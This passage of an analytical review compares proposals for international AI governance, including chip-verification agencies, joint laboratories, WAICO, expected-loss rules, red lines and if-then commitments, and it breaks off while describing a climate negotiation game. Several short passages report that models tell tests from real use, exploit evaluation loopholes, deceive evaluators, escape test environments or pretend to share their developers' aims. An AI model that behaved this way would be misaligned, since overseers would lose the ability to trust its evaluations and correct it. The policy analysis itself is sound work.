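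The Institute for Law & AI describes an intermediate proposal by Trager and colleagues. Each state would regulate its own developers, and an international organisation would certify the state. Members would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries that fail aviation standards. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter laboratories, so company secrets would be safer. But the organisation would depend on national regulators, who may want domestic companies to win.

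*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted in 2025) lays out a path to the strictest version. It starts with national rules for training runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An International AI Agency would then grow out of the existing network of government AI institutes. It would first test models, then monitor states' compliance, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check that chips were where they should be.

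In one check Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This limited disclosure resembles that of the sensor at the Soviet missile plant.

Access to chips would also be the incentive for states to join. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports. A state that can make or smuggle advanced chips would have less reason to accept the terms.

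Belfield expects the plan's threshold to rise over time so that it catches only a few frontier models, which keeps the burden on industry low. But a rising threshold would miss more and more dangerous models. A model that helps someone grow a pathogen does not become safer when a stronger model appears, and the cost of training such a model falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates that Ho and colleagues cite. Belfield acknowledges that large efficiency gains would weaken the case for his institutions. Rules based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

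Nuclear history gives two more reasons for caution. First, the IAEA developed slowly. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. An AI agency that took forty years to mature would be of little use. Second, the United States proposed an international authority with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. On their account, the later treaty became possible because both superpowers were by then vulnerable and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. China could likewise object that a chip agreement designed by the United States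 and its allies was meant to lock in American dominance.

### A joint laboratory

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" describe very different laboratories. The most modest is Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models for safety research. Others want the laboratory to build models itself. Slusallek, the scientific director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, would let data and knowledge flow freely among the partners. Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility, while a global moratorium stopped everyone else from training models above a set size.

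An open laboratory could hand a dangerous capability to anyone who uses its results, while a closed one would have to keep secrets among scientists from many countries. Hatz cites Ord's account of how Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project's security. Companies may not do better. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company was secure enough that it could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees from stealing its models. A single heavily guarded site might be safer than several lightly guarded ones, but one successful theft there would expose everything.

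A laboratory with a monopoly would also need someone to enforce the moratorium, so it cannot replace the inspection agency. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies, which he thinks would be more legitimate and secure than a project run by one company or one state. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well and absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come in the final phase. Until then, the partnership would be competing in the race, which would give its rivals reason to speed up.

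The modest version avoids this problem but has smaller ones. Companies might refuse to share their models, and the laboratory might hire away safety researchers who could have influenced development from inside the companies. Kaushik and Korda, two critics in the Institute for Law & AI's review, add that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, whereas researchers disagree about what making AI safe means. This objection is stronger against a single project than against a laboratory that funds several approaches.

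### Many bodies without a centre

The Carnegie Endowment doubts that any of these institutions could govern AI alone. It expects a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, through UN treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, networks of cities and coalitions of investors.

This arrangement lets different institutions work on science, access and military uses at the same time. Each can choose its members to suit the subject, so a few capable states can move ahead without waiting for the rest. They can also start with voluntary agreements instead of spending years on a treaty. But nobody coordinates the work, which leads to gaps and duplication. States can also forum shop, taking an issue to whichever body suits them or founding a new one. The Carnegie Endowment points to cyberspace, where discord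 among the major powers has left governance extremely fragmented.

The case for many bodies is weaker if they all do the same thing. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Geith and colleagues, who coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions in 2025 and found them concentrated in Europe, with only weak differences in function. AI governance therefore already has the many bodies of a regime complex but little division of labour among them.

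Some proposals would add a central institution. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends a UN platform mandated by the General Assembly. Experts would discuss routine risks, specialised organisations would handle risks in their sectors, and national leaders would meet to discuss the most serious ones. In an emergency, states would coordinate to suspend experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows. The table listing these measures gives no body the power to order them. The project had leaders from Beijing and Cambridge, but the writing group came from Chinese research institutes and the conference. The text also criticises controls on technology exports.

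SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a proposal from an American think tank, would build on the G20 and let any company with generative AI above a computing threshold join and vote. States together would have twice as many votes as companies together, and each state's share would depend on how many such companies it hosts. If one country hosted half of them, its government would hold a third of all votes (leaving aside the minimum of one vote per state) and its companies a sixth, so together they could block anything that needed a majority. The forum would set voluntary standards, and regulators would review one another's compliance. Including companies could bring in evidence that other forums lack, but this formula would also give the leading country a near-veto over its own supervision.

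### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and a thirteen-point plan for global AI governance at an AI conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

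Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. WAICO also aims to widen access to AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, but WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes.

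Twelve of the founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are Asian and ten are African, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The reports do not list the United States or any European Union member among the founders. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. WAICO was then still settling its leadership and governance. Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no inspections, model tests or voting rules.

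A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues compared the planned organisation with fourteen other AI governance bodies and texts. They scored how much weight each gives to several principles and combined the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also rated how open the membership is, from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body. A third score, from 0 to 5, counts how many of five formal features are in place: a published charter, a permanent staff, a budget, rules for taking decisions and a settled list of members. These are some of the results:

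| Body or text | Orientation | Openness of membership | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Network of government AI institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

No existing organisation combined universal membership with an orientation score as strongly positive as WAICO's. Only a declaration that China issued in 2023 came close. Guey and colleagues think WAICO will most likely act as a coordinating body for developing countries, which could agree on a position there and take it to the UN. They also see it as a potential rival to the Western clubs.

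The index has a flaw that matters for dual-use AI. It subtracts safety from development, so an organisation that cares greatly about both can get the same score as one that cares about neither. Guey and colleagues also inferred WAICO's aims from its founders' statements, and they had not tested whether other coders would give the same scores.

Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO: that its members would mostly be developing countries, that states would not have to accept particular political values to join, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly advanced economies founded in 2020. The founding list fits the first prediction, and nothing in Xinhua's account contradicts the second. At least two countries, Brazil and Serbia, belong to both organisations, which is still a small overlap. These predictions were fairly easy to get right,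 because reports of which regions the invited countries came from were already circulating. Their score for WAICO's formal structure is now out of date, because the organisation has since gained a signed founding agreement and a list of members.

WAICO could help countries without an AI industry use the technology and take common positions. It is less well placed to restrain the strongest models. China is the only founder with developers near the frontier, and those running a programme to widen access to AI must also decide which capabilities to withhold.

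### One dangerous finding under four designs

A hypothetical case shows how the designs differ. A government institute in country A tests a new model and finds that it gives serious help to people who want to grow a dangerous virus. The developer is in country B and plans to release the model in three weeks. In this hypothetical, each body works as its designers intend.

| Design | Who learns of it | Who judges it | Who can act | What stays secret |
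|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | The panel, if the institute tells it; later, everyone | The experts | Country B and the developer | The dangerous answers, and perhaps the model's name until it is fixed |
| Inspection agency | The agency's staff, then its governing board | Inspectors, against an agreed standard | Country B; the agency can threaten its certificate | The model's weights, the test questions and the dangerous answers |
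| Joint laboratory that builds the model | Its own safety staff, then the partner governments | The laboratory's review board | The laboratory, by withholding the model | Nearly everything, including from states outside the project |
| Overlapping bodies | The institute's partners, and whomever they choose to tell | Several bodies, perhaps with different verdicts | Country B, the developer, and companies that sell synthetic DNA | Whatever each body decides to withhold |

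In three of the four designs, only country B or the developer can stop the release. The panel can make it embarrassing to go ahead, but a report that takes a year will arrive long after the three weeks end. The agency can repeat the test and find country B in breach of its obligations, but cutting off its chips would probably take months and would not recall a model already released. The joint laboratory can act at once because it owns the model, but it also has the most to lose by doing so, since its staff would have to condemn years of their own work. It also has no authority over a company outside the project.

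One advantage of the overlapping bodies here is that they offer more places to intervene. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests even if country B does nothing. But the institute has no duty to tell any particular body. If countries A and B are rivals, country B may hear of the danger from a newspaper, or dismiss a warning as an attempt to delay a competitor.

Three kinds of information need protection, and each needs a different rule. The model's answers about the virus could help an attacker, so very few people should see them. The test questions must stay private because a developer that knows them could train the model to pass. The company's technical details have commercial and perhaps military value. A warning can omit all three. The institute could report that the model exceeds an agreed danger level, how confident the institute is in that finding and what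 it wants country B to do. A second institute that both countries trust could then repeat the test without publishing the questions or answers.

If the developer has already published the weights, no panel, agency or laboratory can retrieve the copies. Keeping the finding secret would still deny attackers a hint, but it would also keep health services and DNA suppliers from preparing, so the warning has to go to more people even though this increases the risk of a leak.

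None of the four designs includes an emergency procedure. Gutierrez, in a proposal that the Institute for Law & AI reviews, suggests one based on Interpol's red notices, which alert police forces to wanted people. An international secretariat would issue an alert about a dangerous system, and the developer could challenge it before an arbitration board. The review also cites a 1986 convention that requires states to give early notice of nuclear accidents. This precedent doesn't fully fit AI. A nuclear accident is hard to hide because neighbouring countries can detect radiation that crosses the border, but a bad test result might never become known outside the institute and the company. A duty to warn would therefore work best if several institutes tested the same model and each knew that another might report first.

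### Every state or a few, one body or many

Supporters of universal membership argue that an epidemic would also reach countries that had no part in building the model. Those countries are also more likely to adopt rules they helped write. The World Internet Conference holds that only the UN has the legitimacy to balance the interests of nearly 200 governments. Those who favour a small group reply that a text every country can accept often contains only weak commitments. Belfield counts only five to ten companies that matter for frontier AI, so a few governments could regulate most of it. Supporters of universal membership can answer that small groups are hard to enlarge, because states left out at the start may not want to join later on terms set by others. Ho and colleagues share this worry but think urgent risks may still need a small group first.

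The argument for a small group is convincing when states must share secrets or restrain their own developers. But the group would have to include the most capable states, and most of the proposed groups are made up of friendly states instead. WAICO lacks the United States, and Belfield's partnership leaves agreements with adversaries until last. SCSP's proposal comes closer to including the capable states, because it would admit any state with a company above the computing threshold, and SCSP wants China to join. SCSP argues that even a deadlocked forum with China would help keep Beijing from gathering other states under rival rules. That benefit would go to Washington, so China would still need its own reason to join.

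Whether to centralise is a separate question from how many states should take part, since a small group can build one strong body and all the world's states can divide their work among dozens. A central body gives states a single place to report dangers and can offer them access to AI in return for restraint. It also makes forum shopping harder. But a treaty takes years, and a single quarrel can then paralyse all the body's work. With many bodies, the others can keep working when one fails, and states can try different methods and copy those that succeed. But in an emergency, each body may assume that another is dealing with it.

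The pathogen case suggests that states need to centralise much less than either camp thinks. Science, standards and access can stay in separate institutions with different members. The institute in country A lacks a common danger level, a contact in country B who must answer, and a second tester whom both sides accept. Rival governments could agree on those three things without creating a world AI agency. They would still have to decide in advance how bad a test result must be before country B has to delay a release, which would be the hardest part to negotiate.

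## Proposed rules for acting before the evidence is settled

How bad a test result must be before a government acts depends on how harmful it would be to act too early or too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

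The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two ways companies and governments try to ease the dilemma of whether to act before the evidence is settled. Some set triggers in advance, so that new evidence of a risk leads to a specific measure. Others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. If there is no evidence either way, a model can be released under the first approach but not the second.

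*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues against waiting for proof. Early studies of the ozone hole and global warming predicted damage before anyone had detected it, which gave people a reason to look for it. But those predictions relied on well-tested chemistry and physics, and people who forecast the effects of AI have nothing comparable.

### When acting early pays

A simple rule is to act if the probability of a disaster times the loss it would cause exceeds the cost of preventing it:

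pL > C

Suppose a new model might cause a disaster that would cost $400 billion. Delaying its release would cost $10 billion and would give the developer time to remove the danger. Two experts accept these figures, but one puts the probability of disaster at 10 percent and the other at 0.5 percent. Both decide by comparing the expected loss from a disaster with the cost of delay. The first expects a loss of $40 billion and wants the delay, while the second expects a loss of $2 billion and does not.

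The disagreement matters less for other measures (these figures, too, are invented):

| Measure | Cost | Benefit if the risk is 10% | Benefit if the risk is 0.5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hotline that prevents a tenth of the expected loss | $0.1 billion | $4 billion | $0.2 billion | Both experts accept it |
| The delay | $10 billion | $40 billion | $2 billion | They disagree |
| A ban on all similar models | $60 billion | $40 billion | $2 billion | Both reject it |

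A forum can therefore adopt cheap measures without settling how large the risk is. For the delay, it would have to combine the two estimates, and its choice of method would decide the policy. The ordinary average is 5.25 percent, which gives an expected loss of $21 billion and favours the delay. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for probabilities that differ by large factors, is about 2.2 percent, which gives an expected loss of about $9 billion and favours the release.

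The rule also counts losses in every country, which no single government does. If the developer's country would bear a tenth of the damage but the whole cost of the delay, the delay would cost it $10 billion and bring it a benefit of only $4 billion, even by the cautious expert's estimate. Other countries would have to share the cost or press it to act.

### When to test first

A government could also pay for better evidence before it decides. Suppose it thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right, and a perfect test would show which one is. Without the test, it should choose the delay, which costs $10 billion. With the test, it would pay $10 billion half the time and accept an expected loss of $2 billion the other half, an average of $6 billion. The test is therefore worth up to $4 billion.

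This assumes that nothing goes wrong during the test. If the model is already in use and more than a fifth of the danger falls within the testing period, the government should withdraw the model at once, even if the test is free. Suspending the model during the test removes that danger, and is worthwhile as long as the suspension and the test together cost less than $4 billion.

A poor test may be worth nothing. If a test missed 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 20 percent of harmless ones, the expected loss after a clean result would still be about $12 billion, so the government would choose the delay whatever the test showed. Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes such errors a practical concern.

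### Where the calculation fails

The rule compares acting with not acting as if both were final. In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, because whoever makes it cannot change it after learning more. A developer can delay publishing a model's weights and still publish them later, but cannot get them back once they are published. This favours delay, though the case is weaker because regulations and the agencies that enforce them can also be hard to undo.

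Extreme losses cause a different problem. If a disaster would cost a million billion dollars, a chance of one in 100,000 justifies the $10 billion delay, and a chance of one in a million does not. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for a technology without a track record. Some people regard human extinction as an infinite loss. In that case, any chance above zero justifies any cost, and the rule no longer helps anyone choose between measures.

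When experts cannot give a probability, one alternative is to minimise the largest possible regret. If the government delays and there was no danger, its regret is $10 billion. If it does not delay and the disaster happens, its regret is $390 billion, the loss minus the cost of the delay. Under this rule, it should therefore delay. But it would reach the same answer for any sufficiently large disaster someone can imagine, so people would argue about which scenarios to take seriously instead of about the probability p.

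### Fixed red lines

A red line is a prohibition that applies in all circumstances. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society organisations launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on verifiable and enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The campaign gives examples without endorsing a particular list. They cover both uses of AI, such as handing over the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system, and what systems can do, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation.

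Red lines avoid the calculation by treating some losses as too large for any benefit to outweigh. This reasoning is convincing for nuclear launches, where a state gives up little by keeping a person in charge, but it is harder to apply to capabilities. One of the campaign's examples is AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. A model could cross that line and later fall back behind it without changing, because defenders got faster.

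The campaigners want national regulators to license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the IAEA to check compliance independently. For now, developers judge their own models. The campaign cites OpenAI's policy of halting further development of a model with critical offensive cyber capabilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can lift the halt on its own, so the policy is closer to a conditional commitment than a red line.

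Red lines can fail in several ways. A ban on AI that finds software flaws might also block the tools that defenders use. A developer might discover only after training that its model has a forbidden capability. A company could also get around the red line on self-improvement by authorising the model to improve itself.

One proposal is to set a warning threshold below each red line. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that Chinese and Western scientists proposed this at a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. Developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system has a low probability of causing harm. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment.

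The less often models are tested, the further the threshold should be below the red line. If the METR time horizon doubles every seven months, it more than triples in a year. With yearly tests, the threshold would have to be below a third of the red line, or a model could pass both between tests. With tests every three months, about three quarters of the red line would be enough. These margins assume steady progress and accurate measurement, but METR had no robust measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol. Groups in laboratory games also cooperate less when they do not know exactly where a danger threshold lies.

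Defenders of red lines also point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The precedent suits bans on uses of AI better than bans on models, because inspectors cannot weigh a model and confirm that it is gone, as they can with a chemical. The campaigners add that the same six areas of risk, ranging from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety, came up independently at each of their workshops. But people who attend workshops on red lines probably already favour them, and agreeing that cyberattacks are a concern is much easier than agreeing on which model to ban.

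Governments have made little progress on the campaign's timetable. The talks on autonomous weapons, one of the six areas, ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Four days later, a General Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The draft did not concern red lines, but the vote suggests that a resolution on them would also divide the Assembly.

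On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader and less specific request, calling on states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. States would need such methods before they could enforce a red line on capabilities.

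### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a specified step if a specified capability or event is observed. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example about weapons of mass destruction. A company or regulator first chooses a "tripwire", a capability that requires further protection. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* describes one such tripwire, the ability to stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Models without the capability face no burdensome restrictions.

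The protection has to cover the weights as well as the model's answers. Anyone with the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, so a developer that improves the refusals but lets the weights leak has not kept its promise in any useful sense.

Experts who disagree about p can still accept the same commitment. The sceptic expects the tripwire never to be reached, so he thinks he gives up little by agreeing. The cautious expert expects it to be reached soon and gets a measure that the sceptic would otherwise have opposed. They still have to agree on what would count as reaching it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests six capabilities that might deserve such commitments. In another paper, Karnofsky (2024) argues for releasing imperfect risk rules early and revising them, since mature ones may take too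 long to develop.

Companies have gone further with if-then commitments than states have. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, though most such efforts remain voluntary. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes these policies as roadmaps that help a company's security keep pace with its models. A company cannot build strong defences against foreign spies within a week of a worrying test result, so the trigger has to come well before the defences are needed.

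A developer that decides whether its own model has reached the tripwire has an obvious incentive not to look closely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside the laboratory, with continuing access to training, and setting checkpoints that apply when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no rule gives an outside evaluator such a continuing role. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is only guidance, names models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments.

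Before the United States or China can warn the other of an AI incident, it must require its own companies to report serious ones, and the two governments must then agree on a threshold for notification, as the consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Even then, the government that learns of an incident may keep quiet. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at Trivium China, thinks Beijing would withhold information after a major security incident, judging by its conduct during COVID-19, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Her prediction rests on one precedent, but any commitment to notify is weak if only the government responsible for giving notice can see that an incident has occurred.

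Critics also doubt that anyone will stop when a trigger is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a blog post, lists triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, and the industry has not paused. However, nobody had promised to pause, and the triggers were chosen with hindsight. The example shows how easily people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, which is also a reason to write triggers down in advance.

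*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would extend the approach to states. One objection is that states would then race to the brink and hope to stop there. The paper answers that once the most powerful states have signed, each will want to check that the others comply. That is probably true, but Coe and Vaynman's model shows that a state's wish to inspect a rival does not make the rival willing to be inspected. A more practical answer is to set the trigger early, though this would cause more false alarms.

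### Graded response levels

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, proposes that China and the United States raise or lower their response to AI as the risk changes, rather than rely on a single line between safe and dangerous. He argues that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw that line clearly. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean article by 최 that draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that he made the proposal after the September 2026 summit between the two countries' presidents.

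The scale would need shared definitions. Liu wants the two countries to agree on how much autonomous behaviour is dangerous, which actions by a model count as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Neither side would have to share model parameters or core technology, and the cooperation would continue even if their rivalry got worse. He also says American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed. That would be a much larger concession for the United States than for China.

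A graded response fits the expected-loss rule better than a red line does. In the invented example, the hotline is worthwhile once the probability of disaster exceeds 0.25 percent, the delay once it exceeds 2.5 percent and the ban once it exceeds 15 percent. Governments following the rule would take stronger measures step by step as the evidence of danger grew. Each mistake would also do less harm, since a false alarm at a low level might lead only to a phone call and a second test.

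It is unclear who would move the level. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster wrote that the participants must jointly draw the line between genuine threats and technological competition, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. Suppose each government independently recognises a real danger 80 percent of the time and mistakes a false danger for a real one 10 percent of the time. If both must agree to raise the level, they will respond to 64 percent of real dangers and 1 percent of false ones. If either can raise it alone, those figures rise to 96 percent and 19 percent. It would therefore make sense to let either government trigger a minor step, such as a second test, but require both to agree to a major one.

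Governments could misuse the scale by raising the level to slow a competitor. A Chinese expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* warns against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Developers could also stay just below the next level for years. The greatest weakness of a scale is that there may always be another step before the one that stops training, and people who want red lines could reasonably ask for a red line at the top.

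### Treaties that states can change

The remaining devices deal with uncertainty through the treaty's form. A framework treaty creates general duties and regular meetings but leaves specific limits to later protocols, so states can join before they know what the limits should be. The ozone treaty also lets its members tighten existing limits without negotiating a new protocol. But states may never agree on the later protocols. The convention that hosts the talks on autonomous weapons has this structure, and its members have not yet agreed on a protocol for those weapons.

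*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), by the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, offers a theory of when states choose flexible agreements. It distinguishes uncertainty about the state of the world, about what other states are doing and about what they want. The more uncertain states are about the consequences of an agreement, the more flexibility they should build into it. They should also want more flexibility when they disagree strongly about how to divide the gains, because they lose less from poor terms that last only a few years. Flexibility should decrease as the number of members grows, since renegotiation becomes harder. When states are uncertain about each other's behaviour, they need a central body to collect information, which a review clause cannot replace.

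On this theory, a small group of advanced states could revise its limits on AI often, while a treaty with nearly 200 members should contain principles that seldom need to change. Koremenos and colleagues derived these expectations by assuming that states pursue their interests rationally, and case studies in the same journal issue tested them on existing institutions. Alexander Wendt objected in that issue that the approach treats uncertainty as if the probabilities were known. His objection is serious for AI, where experts' estimates differ twentyfold or experts cannot give a number.

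States can build flexibility into a treaty with a review date, which requires them to reconsider the terms; an expiry date, which ends the treaty unless they renew it; or an escape clause, which lets one state suspend its duties while the treaty stays in force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, with a review conference every five years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a more drastic exit than an escape clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

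A limit on AI capabilities would need a much shorter term. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon grows about elevenfold in two years, so a limit that was strict at signing would soon be either irrelevant or a ban on ordinary products. An expiry date keeps states from being stuck with an outdated limit, but it also lets a state that no longer wants any limit refuse to renew. Negotiators should also expect developers to prepare their largest training runs for the day after the limit expires.

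Escape clauses are especially risky for AI. In the same journal issue, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that a state should have to give something up when it uses an escape clause in a trade agreement, because otherwise it would use the clause too often. A state can lower a tariff it raised in an emergency, but if it suspends a limit on training for six months, it can return to the treaty with a finished model. An escape clause for AI would therefore have to cover what happens to the model afterwards, for example by requiring the state to keep it in a monitored facility.

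### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

Uncertainty may also help states reach an agreement. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argue that people accept fair rules more readily behind a "veil of uncertainty", when they do not know how the rules will affect them. Suppose two states are equally likely to lead in AI, and a proposed rule would leave the leader 3 units worse off and the other state 5 units better off. Before they know which of them will lead, each expects to gain 1 unit on average, so both accept, but a state that already knew it was the leader would refuse.

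In this example, better information destroys an agreement that both states wanted, even though a test would help a government deciding alone. A forum planning both a scientific assessment and a treaty might therefore do better to agree on how it will respond to the findings before the experts deliver them.

Countries negotiating over AI already have some idea of which of them a rule would favour. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", the Center for American Progress reports. Both countries already have a position to defend in that race. They know much less about which of them would suffer the first serious accident, so rules on warnings and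 emergency help are better suited than limits on capability to a bargain that depends on neither side knowing who will benefit.

Expiry dates reduce states' uncertainty about how a rule will affect them, and that uncertainty helps them agree on fair rules. Brennan and Buchanan expect more of it when rules last, because nobody can foresee their position in twenty years. A two-year limit is easier to correct, but each state can guess who will gain from it. States could get some of both advantages by adopting permanent procedures for setting numerical limits that expire.

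### When the parties disagree about the trigger

Since the evidence will often be ambiguous, it matters what happens while the parties argue about it:

| Device | Who decides | What happens during a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | Developers today; regulators and a treaty body under the proposals | Work continues until someone shows a violation |
| Conditional commitment | The developer or an outside evaluator | The release goes ahead, unless the developer must first show safety |
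| Response levels | Both governments, or either one | The level stays where it is |
| Framework treaty | Its members, by consensus or by vote | Only the general duties apply |
| Review date | The members | The old terms continue |
| Expiry date | Nobody; renewal needs the members' consent | The limits end |
| Escape clause | Usually the state that invokes it | That state is free of the limit |

Most of these defaults favour whoever wants to continue. States that worry about missed alarms could ask for a short automatic suspension instead. If one government presented a serious test result, the other would have to delay the release for, say, thirty days while a tester accepted by both repeated the test. To discourage false alarms, each government might get only two requests a year and lose one whenever the second test found nothing. A government would still have to believe that its rival was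 not using the thirty days to catch up, so the delay would be easiest to accept if it applied only to releases and not to research. With that limit, it would not address the risk from a model that is dangerous while still inside the laboratory.

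## Experiments, crisis exercises and joint model tests

An agreement to delay a dangerous model can break down because a government does not want to keep it, because officials cannot carry it out in time, or because two institutes get different results from the same model. Economists have studied willingness to cooperate by having students play games for money. In role-playing exercises, participants act as governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. Since 2024, a network of government institutes has jointly tested AI models, largely to find out how much the results depend on the testing method.

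### Paying to avoid a shared loss

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes a game that 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. A group could avert a disaster by contributing enough poker chips. Each player had €11, enough to buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed. If the group contributed too few, every member lost €15. Each player also had €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money.

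Each student first proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. After seeing everyone's proposals and pledges, the students chose how many chips to give. The experimenters ran four versions with ten groups each and did not tell the players that the game was about the climate.

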